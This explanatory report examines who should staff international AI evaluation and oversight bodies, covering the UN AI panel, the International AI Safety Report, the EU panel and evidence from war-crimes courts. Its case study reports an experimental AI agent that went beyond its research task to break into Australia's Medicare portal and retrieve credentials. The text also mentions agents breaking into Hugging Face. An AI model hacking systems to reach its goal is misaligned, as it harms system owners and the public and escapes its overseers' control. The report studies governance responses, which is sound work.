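# Domestic and International Staffing of International AI Evaluation and Oversight Bodies

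## International AI evaluation and who might staff it

International AI evaluation means testing AI systems, or weighing the evidence about them, on behalf of more than one country. International AI oversight also checks whether developers and governments keep to the rules that bind them. Organisations that do either kind of work need board members, experts, employees and inspectors. If a company in one country builds a system that affects people in another, the founders of such an organisation have to decide whether people from the second country should hold any of these positions, and which ones. The founders of war-crimes courts, weapons inspectorates and commissions of inquiry faced much the same decision and did not all make the same choice.

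### Evaluating and overseeing

An evaluation body tests AI systems or assesses the evidence about them, and reports what it finds. The group behind the International AI Safety Report assesses evidence. Its independent experts bring together the science for policymakers and make no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* (updated 2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute is a national example of a testing body. The government announced it as a source of expertise to monitor and test emerging AI and share information about the risks, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025).

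An oversight body checks whether AI developers or states follow rules, and can act on the result or ask others to act. The regulator that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in November 2026 would be one. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, he said it would oversee security controls while companies develop and deploy AI systems, evaluate models independently, and impose significant penalties. Evaluation and oversight are therefore functions that one organisation can combine.

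*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of ideas for new organisations, sorts 49 proposals into seven models. One model is scientific consensus-building, a form of evaluation for which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual precedent. Another is the enforcement of standards or restrictions, which is oversight. The review opens with a list of design questions that founders would still have to settle, such as how centralised the organisation should be and whether it should vote by consensus or simple majority, but the list does not include the nationality of staff.

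### Four ways of taking part

"Australia should have a place" could mean at least four things, and they carry very different amounts of power.

It could mean a governing seat that belongs to the Australian state, whoever occupies it. The government chooses its representative, tells them how to vote and can replace them at any time. Holders of such seats typically decide budgets, mandates and appointments.

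It could mean an expert seat that an Australian holds in a personal capacity, as the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI do. The expert has a formal say over the findings and takes no instructions from home. In practice, the distinction between a personal seat and a national one is not always clear. Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, sat on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls him "Australia's representative" there, on the same page that describes the authors as independent. None of this suggests that anyone instructed him, but a reader in another country could reasonably wonder which kind of seat he held.

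A third possibility is a job at the body, either as salaried or seconded staff. The body hires, pays and can dismiss its salaried staff. Seconded staff are officials on loan from a government that remains their employer, so their next promotion depends on people outside the body. Neither kind has a vote, but they have a good deal of influence because they design the tests, clean the data and write the first draft of most reports.

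Finally, an Australian might join a visiting team that goes to a laboratory or data centre for a few days or weeks to run tests or inspect records. The team decides little about what happens afterwards, but its members may see more than anyone else in the organisation, including unreleased models, logs and security arrangements. A developer or its government may care far more about who is on the visiting team than about who votes on the organisation's board.

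Different people can therefore hold voting power and access to secrets. A delegate on the governing board can help decide a body's whole programme without ever seeing a model, while an inspector may have extensive access but almost no say in decisions. An argument for or against domestic staff (nationals of the affected country in the case at hand) may work for one of these positions and fail completely for another.

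### The Medicare portal breach

The affected country is the one whose population bears the effects of an AI system, wherever its makers work. The developer's country is where the company or laboratory that makes the system is based. People in the affected country need not be customers of the developer. In June 2026, a system that had no customers affected Australia.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not mean to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One research task concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An AI agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing and running commands) was supposed to answer from published statistics.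 It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs as a public portal for figures on the country's national health insurance. The agent found that, without an account or password, it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It opened non-public files and wrote its own files to the server.

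Documents the government tabled in parliament that November show how the news spread. The table draws mainly on the timeline based on those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The last row comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Who learned of the breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | No one, by OpenAI's account | The agent broke into the portal during an internal run |
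| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | A review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | No one in Australia yet | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff | A daily sweep of that inbox |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | Services Australia confirmed the flaw, told the directorate and took the portal offline |
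| 17 September | Senior advisers to the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher | A briefing from the agency's security chief |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, other ministers' offices, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security office | Gallagher's team told the ministers' offices; officials spread the word the same day |
| 24 September | The public | Albanese told reporters in New York |

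The breach thus went unreported to Australia for 83 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 of those days. OpenAI said it found the breach during an extensive review of cases in which its models had behaved unexpectedly (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). That review followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. In that case, the affected country was also the developer's.

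Australia was responsible for the further nine-day delay between the email and the call to the prime minister's office. The AI Safety Institute, the only Australian body whose job is to evaluate AI, also found out on the ninth day. A ministerial staffer had texted to ask whether Services Australia had involved the institute, and the security chief replied that it had not.

OpenAI's account to Australia also changed. In the email of 10 September, the company's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that let a user into a system. A briefing document for Gallagher included the same assurance eight days later. But *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's public apology of 28 September, listed credentials among what the model had retrieved from Services Australia, according to the list as IT-Online reproduced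 it. OpenAI and the government both maintained that they had found no sign of access to anyone's medical records. Services Australia could check its own logs, but it relied heavily on OpenAI for an account of what the agent had been doing and where else it had been.

### What the October hearing established

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared in Sydney before the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to come. Kwon apologised and explained the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he told the committee the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the organisations concerned. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that he also said staff had thought of the breach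 as a technical situation and so wrote to their technical counterparts. He accepted that the company should have gone to ministers directly.

Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, which it was not obliged to do. According to The Standard, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the committee that the decision to notify was at their own discretion. Both said they would welcome a law that required it. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had searched for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none, which is somewhat reassuring but again relies on a company's report on its own records.

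Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and that it had told the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

The case offers only limited support for including Australians in an international AI body. An Australian on a panel in Geneva would not have spotted the intrusion in June unless the panel had access to OpenAI's training records, and with that access a Canadian might have spotted it just as well. Australia had no right to be told about the intrusion. An Australian colleague might have been a real but fairly modest help later, by knowing that a tip-off inbox was the wrong place to send this kind of news and which office to call instead.

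The case makes it harder to say which country is "the" affected one. Information Age reported that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted against their users' intentions. In a war-crimes court, it is clear from the start whose war is being judged, but no one could have listed the countries affected by these incidents in advance, and Australia did not know for weeks that it was one of them.

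### Legitimacy and representation

Suppose that an international body had investigated the breach and announced that no patient's record had left the portal. Whether it had the authority to investigate is a question of normative legitimacy, which depends on law or moral argument, such as a treaty, Australia's consent or a fair procedure. Whether Australians accept that authority as justified is a question of sociological legitimacy, which depends on their attitudes. Either can exist without the other, since people may dismiss a body backed by a flawless treaty or trust one that has no legal standing.

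Claims about sociological legitimacy need evidence of what people think about the specific point at issue. The Straits Times reported that in a JWS Research poll in August 2026, before the breach became public, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. This suggests that Australians are wary of AI, but it doesn't show whether they would more readily believe an evaluation body if some of its examiners were Australian.

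At the hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI wanted "democratic societies" to "have a say" in how the technology develops. Two kinds of representation could give them one. A person can represent a country by acting on its behalf, pursuing its interests and usually taking its instructions. Or the members of a body can resemble the people it affects, much as a good survey sample resembles a population, without having to vote as those people want. Political theorists call this descriptive representation, and under the principle of fair reflection, courts should have it.

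Someone who holds a state's seat on a governing body openly acts for that state. An expert or staff member can at most represent a country by resembling its people, because anyone who took orders from their government would no longer be serving in a personal capacity. Much of the suspicion of domestic staff comes from a fear that they will quietly act for their country as well.

### Four positions on nationality

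People who design international bodies can guarantee places to affected countries. The argument is that people affected by a system have a claim to take part, and that they know things about their own institutions that outsiders do not. But with a hundred or more organisations on OpenAI's list, a body that gave every affected country a seat might become very large, or might have to rotate its seats too fast for anyone to learn the job.

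They can instead exclude nationals of the affected country to keep the investigation impartial. An official from Services Australia, whose colleagues took a day and a half to see OpenAI's email, would have an obvious interest in how an investigator described that delay. But the same reasoning applies to Americans, whose country has an interest in its own AI companies. Barring Australians but not Americans would favor the United States, and barring both would exclude many of the people who understand either the system or the damage.

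A mixed body combines domestic and international members under safeguards. Members withdraw from cases in which others could doubt their impartiality (recusal), or decisions require more than a simple majority (a supermajority) so that no one group can decide alone. Several mixed criminal courts work roughly this way. The arrangement takes time and money, and it can leave the domestic members outvoted and with little influence if the founders misjudge how many seats each group needs.

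The founders can also ignore nationality and choose staff on merit. A test of whether a model can break into a server ought to give the same result whoever runs it, and nationality is a poor guide to skill. But if most people with experience of the strongest models gained it at or near the companies that build them, choosing on merit could unintentionally fill the body with nationals of the developers' countries.

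An organisation can set different nationality rules for different roles. Its charter could give Australia a vote on the governing board, keep Australians off the team that investigates a breach in Australia, and let the organisation hire programmers regardless of nationality.

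## How current AI bodies choose their members and staff

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members. The General Assembly limited how many of them may come from one country but set no such limit for the staff who help them. As an evaluation body, the panel synthesises and analyses existing research on non-military AI. Its job does not include testing models or enforcing standards.

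### The rules for the UN panel's seats

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. At most two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The Secretary-General selects a list of 40 people based on expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. He must also give "due consideration" to people whom governments nominate, but a nomination does not entitle the government to a seat. The members then elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

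The limit on affiliation was added late. In June 2025, the United Nations (2025) published a draft that limited only how many panel members could share a nationality. Under that draft, a company with laboratories in a dozen countries could in principle have had a dozen researchers on the panel, as long as each had a different nationality.

Anyone could apply to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through an open call, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Secretary-General António Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly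 appointed all of them later that month.

Neither the resolution nor the FAQ gives weights for the criteria, so an outsider can't tell how often, if ever, the reviewers had to pass over a stronger candidate for the sake of balance. With 65 applicants per seat, they may have had enough good candidates from every region to avoid doing so.

### Where the members come from

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have 37 nationalities between them. The table sorts the names on the panel's *Panel Members* page into the regional groups the UN uses for elections, so Australia and Israel appear alongside Western Europe.

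| Regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
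| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The UN has 193 member states, so 156 of them have no national on the panel. Most affected countries have, at best, a panel member from the same region.

A member's nationality is also an unreliable guide to where they work. Eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, but only two of them sit on the panel as Americans. The members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all have their main jobs at American universities. Egypt's member teaches in Zürich and Nigeria's in Canada. These members may well know their home countries intimately, but nationality is a rather poor way to select for specific knowledge, such as how a particular health ministry stores its data. It works better as a way to make the panel resemble the world's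 population.

Members' nationalities also don't show their ties to companies. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and is now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that four of the panel's 40 members have their primary jobs at big American technology firms. The panel's own list suggests that he means the members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, who are there as nationals of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. The limit of two Americans doesn't affect them, and neither does the limit of two people per affiliation, because each works for a different firm. Their jobs don't show that they favour their employers, but someone who looked only at nationalities would underestimate how close the panel is to the United States, where these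 firms are based.

### The vote and the objections

The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. It would probably have done so without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

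The US representative objected to the panel's existence, calling it and the UN's related dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reported further complaints that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way" and that authoritarian regimes might influence such international bodies.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine's representative described his links to Russian institutions as a potential conflict of interest. The formal complaint was about his employer, but his nationality probably mattered too.

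The Assembly voted on all 40 names together. This kept hostile governments from blocking individual scientists, but it also meant Ukraine could not contest one appointment without withholding support from the other 39. A separate procedure for conflicts of interest would have given Ukraine a way to raise its objection.

The United States voted no even though two of its nationals were on the list, so giving a country two expert seats does not guarantee its government's acceptance. However, the American government had little reason to see those seats as its own, since neither professor takes its instructions. The vote reflects the positions of governments and provides almost no evidence about sociological legitimacy among the populations they represent.

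### What the panel has produced, and who helps to write it

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs on 3 March 2026. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the panel (2026) wrote that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, and that evaluation expertise is concentrated where companies build AI. A body that wanted testers from every affected country would often have to train them first.

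The members divided into seven working groups by subject, and each member chose which group to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept the work on schedule and had no extra say over the findings. Members could read every other group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. No one in this process served as the delegate of a country or region.

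Ressa told the General Assembly in June that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that her panel's members found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues, according to UN Transcripts' automatically generated record, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Her account should be discounted somewhat because she was describing her own panel to the governments that had appointed it. It is still some evidence against the assumption that experts from rival countries will behave like rival delegations.

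She acknowledged that requiring forty people to agree had moved the report towards the centre, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. Under that rule, a determined minority can keep a finding out of the report, whatever the balance of nationalities on the panel.

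UN employees cannot hold seats, but they do much of the supporting work. The preliminary report credits nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments, including UNESCO, the UN human rights office and the Department of Peace Operations. It also credits three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting. It gives their employers but not their nationalities. The three editors answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The panel has the last word on what they write, which deals with part of the problem of seconded staff, but the university remains their employer.

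On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's members concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people can reliably keep AI agents under control. Qinghua Lu, the panel's Australian member and a research director at CSIRO, commented in the announcement on what AI could learn from safety practices in aviation and medicine. Her membership had not helped Australia learn of the Medicare breach any sooner, because the panel has no right to see developers' records.

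The panel's next annual report should appear in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel. That will be the first scheduled opportunity to change the rules on composition.

### Should governments have had their own seats?

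The first draft of the resolution, from March 2025, set out a different structure for the panel, with two committees. The General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to one, and the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to the other. Members of both would have served in a personal capacity. A month later, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed making the larger committee openly political.

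Their council would have had 40 member states. Each region might have had three or four guaranteed seats, with the rest filled by general election, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have been members. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would have written the annual report. The council would have approved the Secretary-General's choice of experts and, at the end of the year, the report.

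The voting rules were meant to give governments a say without letting any one of them control the report. The council would have started from the experts' text. Any member state could have added a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would have required a two-thirds majority, or 27 of 40 states. The same majority could have approved the report if the council failed to reach consensus. These rules would have protected the experts from a single hostile government, but fourteen states voting together could have blocked approval of the whole report as well as any amendment.

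The white paper was also stricter about who counts as independent. It would have barred from the expert committee anyone whom a government or company currently employed or paid significant sums as a consultant, but not former employees. If the UN had applied this rule to its panel, the four members from American technology firms would have had to give up either their jobs or their seats. Neznamov would have faced the same choice, and Lu probably would have too, since CSIRO is an Australian government agency. A rule that protects a panel from state influence can thus remove an affected country's only expert, particularly where the state employs most of the people who understand the subject.

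The General Assembly created a single panel of 40 individuals, with no council, instead of adopting either version. Oweke's account of the negotiations partly explains this outcome. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Global North countries opposed any such channel. The resolution also left out the rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them.

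Each side in this dispute may have preferred the kind of seat it expected to fill. A poor country with few AI researchers can always send a diplomat to a council but may struggle to place a scientist on a panel that selects for outstanding expertise, while a rich country with many AI researchers has less to fear from open competition. This interpretation is a bit cynical, and the northern countries also had a good argument, which is that people distrust science that governments have edited.

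Before the negotiations, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) made the most developed case for two separate assessments. It proposed that the UN run a slow, broad assessment with governments deeply involved, and that a different organisation publish a fast, scientist-led report on the risks of advanced AI. Its model for the UN assessment was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The full process typically takes five to seven years, but it gives governments a text that they have already accepted and will find awkward to disown.

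Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely scientific process under the UN's name, which they thought might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The UN later set up a panel close to that description. The worry about dilution looks overstated so far, since the panel's September brief on loss of control was forthright. The worry about legitimacy will be hard to judge until governments have had to decide whether to act on a finding they dislike.

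*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers cannot check how independent the panel's members are. Candidates had to disclose their interests to the UN, but the preliminary report includes no declarations by individual members. It names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. The paper calls for published declarations and a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for recusal. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not reflect opposition to having one.

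McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the panel makes a political choice when it decides which effects of AI count as opportunities and which as risks, despite its "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". McNeil thinks the panel has inherited the UN's assumption that poorer countries should adopt AI quickly, which would leave them more dependent on the companies that supply it.

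The UN could answer most of the first criticism without replacing any members. The same steps wouldn't answer McNeil's, and neither would a different mix of nationalities, because members from other countries would bring political assumptions too. It would help if the panel published its internal disagreements in detail. The preliminary report notes that no member is expected to endorse every point, which shows that members disagreed, but not what they disagreed about or who took which side.

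### The AI Safety Report's writers and advisers

The International AI Safety Report, which predates the UN panel, separates governments' nominees from authors more than that panel does. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to that edition under Bengio, its chair, and collectively had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated a representative to a separate Expert Advisory Panel.

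The advisers have the modest duties of advising the chair on the report's content and promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. Governments have nominated different kinds of people. Brazil chose a university professor, and Canada chose its chief science adviser. As of July 2025, Australia had not yet named anyone.

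Australia's industry department called Liming Zhu the country's representative on a page about independent authors. Both descriptions can be right, because the government nominated him as an adviser and the independence the department described applies to the people who write the report.

The advisers' power to change the report is less clear. For the 2024 interim edition, they could comment on drafts and record dissenting views. The Irish representative dissented in a short note, calling the report's general tone "excessively negative". But Pouget and colleagues point out that the British government, which set up the process, had given the chair full editorial control. A nominee could therefore object publicly, much as a state could have done in a footnote under the Oxford proposal, but could not insist on a change.

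The original 30 countries with an adviser were selected because Britain had invited them to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, not because AI systems affect them more than others. Pouget and colleagues note that most of the participating countries had high incomes. Countries that Britain had not invited had no nominee, even if AI systems affected them.

### The European Union's panel and its AI Office

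In the EU, by contrast, the affected countries set up the panel themselves. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading ones. To help enforce the act, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with these models, and can alert it to systemic risks.

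No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, according to the European Commission. The Commission's list has 47 EU nationals, with at least one from each of the 27 member states. Seven countries have reached the limit: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Belgium has as many experts as Germany, and Malta has one. The limit seems to have kept representation fairly even across countries of very different sizes.

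The other 13 experts come from outside the EU: two each from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and one each from Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Australia, China, Egypt and Ukraine. The affected countries hold more than three-quarters of the seats but have still admitted nationals of the two countries where most developers are based. They can be this open because the panel only advises and European officials make the decisions.

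The Commission also publishes the experts' biographies and declarations of interest, as Tucker and colleagues ask the UN to do. Each expert signs a declaration of confidentiality before starting work. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. A body whose members have already promised confidentiality may be able to discuss such incidents more safely than one that has to agree on confidentiality during an emergency.

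Bengio also sits on this panel. He chairs the AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and advises the EU, and he counts as one Canadian in each. Nationality limits spread the seats within a body across countries, but they can't prevent several bodies from relying on the same small group of people.

The limit of three per country applies only to the panel, not to the AI Office's own employees, who do the daily work of enforcement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide. Balancing the staff among 27 countries could plausibly slow recruitment further by shrinking the pool of acceptable candidates for each post. But a shortage of specialists would cause long vacancies even if the office ignored nationality, so slow hiring alone would not show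 that the balancing was to blame.

### National institutes and companies' own evaluators

The UN's panel, the AI Safety Report and the EU's panel all depend heavily on tests that others have run. Some of these testers are national AI safety institutes, which have formed an international network. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues considered the network a natural future home for the AI Safety Report, but thought its institutional future was uncertain.

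The network links national organisations, and a tester at a national institute works for that country's government even when several institutes test a model together. A country with a capable institute therefore gets domestic testers without any quota, but a country with no institute gets none. Most affected countries probably have no institute, given the shortage of expertise the UN panel found.

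Two American initiatives of September 2026 could bring outsiders closer to unreleased models than any of these bodies does. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and the White House agreed an accord with leading developers that provides for auditors. It is unclear whether either will give another country a place. Even if an embedded evaluator were Australian, that alone would not entitle Australia to the evaluator's findings.

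## Whether nationals bring public acceptance or bias

The UN limits how many members of its AI panel may share a nationality, but it does not guarantee any country a place. People who want guaranteed places for affected countries often argue that a country's public will more readily accept findings from a body that includes its citizens. Opponents expect those members to favour their own country. Researchers have collected evidence on both claims, mostly from courts and large international organisations. AI bodies are too new to have produced much evidence.

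### The argument from fair reflection

The legal scholar Harry Hobbs set out the case for domestic members in 2016, writing for the founders of hybrid criminal courts, where domestic and foreign judges sit together. He thought that earlier founders had mixed the two as a political compromise, without working out what purpose the mixture served.

Hobbs points out that these courts have no police force, so they depend on governments to hand over suspects and on witnesses to turn up. Both are more likely to cooperate if they think the court's authority is justified. After a civil war, much of the population may dislike any verdict, so a court that people accept only when they agree with it will struggle. Hobbs therefore emphasizes sociological legitimacy.

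He then argues that people will more readily accept a bench that resembles their society, because members of different communities can see someone like themselves on it. Under this principle of fair reflection, a Cambodian judge resembles Cambodians but does not act for them.

He also thinks that varied experience improves decisions, because judges with different backgrounds notice different things and may reach better-rounded rulings. Hobbs suggests that international courts might have recognised rape and other sexual violence as war crimes sooner if more of their judges had been women. This part of the argument could be true even if the public never found out who the judges were, so opinion polls can't test it.

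His last premise is that international crimes injure both the local society and the wider world, so each should have judges on the bench.

Hobbs sees several limits to this argument. Competence and impartiality come first, and fair reflection decides only between candidates who are already good enough. Years of legal training may make judges think alike wherever they come from. A domestic judge may also belong to one faction, and appointing that judge could reduce confidence among everyone else. Sometimes there is hardly anyone to appoint, as in Cambodia, where only six law graduates survived the Khmer Rouge regime.

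These limits are in some tension with Hobbs's conclusion that hybrid courts should have domestic judges as a matter of principle. A rule for choosing between two qualified candidates is much weaker than a guaranteed seat, which the founders have to fill even if the best domestic candidate is clearly worse than the best foreign one. Hobbs relies largely on training to close the gap between candidates, since a capable local lawyer can learn international criminal law, and he accepts that fair reflection should give way where training isn't enough.

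Hobbs's proposal for the foreign judges gets less attention but may be more useful to an AI body. He complains that founders examine the domestic judge for bias, corruption and incompetence while treating the "international" judge as a neutral expert whose background doesn't matter. He would prefer foreign judges who come from the region (as long as their countries stayed out of the conflict), who trained in the same legal tradition, or who speak a language of the affected country. Sierra Leone's president suggested drawing judges from West Africa, and possibly elsewhere, when he asked the UN for a court. Hobbs sees this as a way to recruit people who understand the place without taking them from either side of the conflict. He adds that neighbouring countries can have old enmities, so founders would have to use judgement.

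For the Medicare breach, the equivalent might be a Canadian or New Zealander who has run a public health database. That person could well know more about what went wrong in the portal than an Australian expert in image recognition.

Dennis Schmidt, an international relations scholar, makes a related but bolder claim on the politics website Good Authority, that domestic judges give local communities authority over the trial. It is hard to see how they could do so and remain impartial, because an impartial judge doesn't take directions from the community. Schmidt himself lists impartiality, witness protection and corruption among the problems that local members can bring. Hobbs's version avoids this difficulty because it requires only that judges resemble the community, but the benefit it claims for the affected country is also smaller.

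### Opinion surveys about the courts

Hobbs tests his argument on the war-crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, neither of which had judges from the countries concerned. Bosnia's ambassador to the UN, Muhamed Sacirbey, complained at the time that it was "absurd" for Muslims, who made up most of the victims, to have no representatives on the Yugoslavia tribunal. In a 2008 survey by the Balkan Monitor, opinions of the tribunal varied enormously across the region.

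| Place | Share with a favourable view of the tribunal, 2008 |
|---|---|
| Albania | 69% |
| Kosovo | 68% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 42% |
| Macedonia | 36% |
| Croatia | 25% |
| Serbia | 19% |

Hobbs thinks the lack of Serbian judges probably contributed to Serbs' feeling that the tribunal was biased. But the tribunal had no judges from Kosovo either, and more than two-thirds of people there supported it. The bench was the same for everyone in the table, so its makeup can't by itself explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

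The choice of defendants is a more obvious explanation. Many Kosovo Albanians saw the tribunal prosecute the leaders of the state that had attacked them, while many Serbs saw it prosecute their own leaders. People in both places could have judged the tribunal by its results without thinking much about the judges' nationalities. Hobbs also cites the political scientist Jelena Subotić, who attributes the persistence of rival ethnic accounts of the war mainly to the lack of a wider programme for dealing with the past, rather than to the tribunal itself.

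Composition may still matter mostly to people whose side loses, because they are looking for a reason to reject the verdict and an all-foreign bench provides one. A Serbian judge might have raised support in Serbia from 19 per cent to 25 or 30. But a Serbian judge who voted to convict might equally have lost respect at home, and one who voted to acquit might have reduced the tribunal's support in Bosnia. The survey can't show which would have happened, because there was no second tribunal with a Serb on the bench for comparison.

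Hobbs's evidence from the Democratic Republic of the Congo is similarly ambiguous. In a 2007 survey in the east of the country, 51 per cent of respondents preferred the national courts, 20 per cent preferred military courts and 26 per cent preferred the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. This shows a preference for justice at home, but national courts differ from the ICC in location, language, procedure and speed as well as in who the judges are. Someone who chose the national courts might have wanted to attend the trial or disliked outsiders running it from Europe, and adding a Congolese judge in The Hague would address neither concern.

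Cambodia's court for the Khmer Rouge, which did have domestic judges, had more support. In 2010, 83 per cent of Cambodians said it should be involved in responding to the regime's crimes. Hobbs thinks the domestic judges probably helped, but he acknowledges that causality is hard to determine and that the conflicts differed. Most of the Khmer Rouge's victims belonged to the same ethnic group as the perpetrators, so the court did not appear to be trying one ethnic group on behalf of another. The survey question was also easier to say yes to, because people could want the court to be involved even if they thought it did its job badly.

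### Experiments that change who is in charge

Researchers can isolate the effect of staff composition by describing the same institution to all respondents and changing only the person in charge.

*Erosion of International Organizations' Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry* (Han and Li, 2024) varied what people were told about the nationality of the president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states. In August 2020, 1,451 Americans were asked to imagine that another country had sued the United States for breaking international law. In this scenario, the judges split seven to seven, and the court's president broke the tie against the United States. One group learned nothing about the president's nationality. Another read that the president was from China and saw a photograph of the court's Chinese judge. A comparison group saw a judge from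 Jamaica, Japan, Russia, Uganda or the United Kingdom.

Everyone then said how far they agreed with four statements, including that the court is necessary and should continue to make rulings. A Chinese court president lowered the average score by 7.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the other five nationalities, including Russian, made a detectable difference. But only about a fifth of the comparison group saw each of these judges, so the study could have missed a smaller effect for any one of them.

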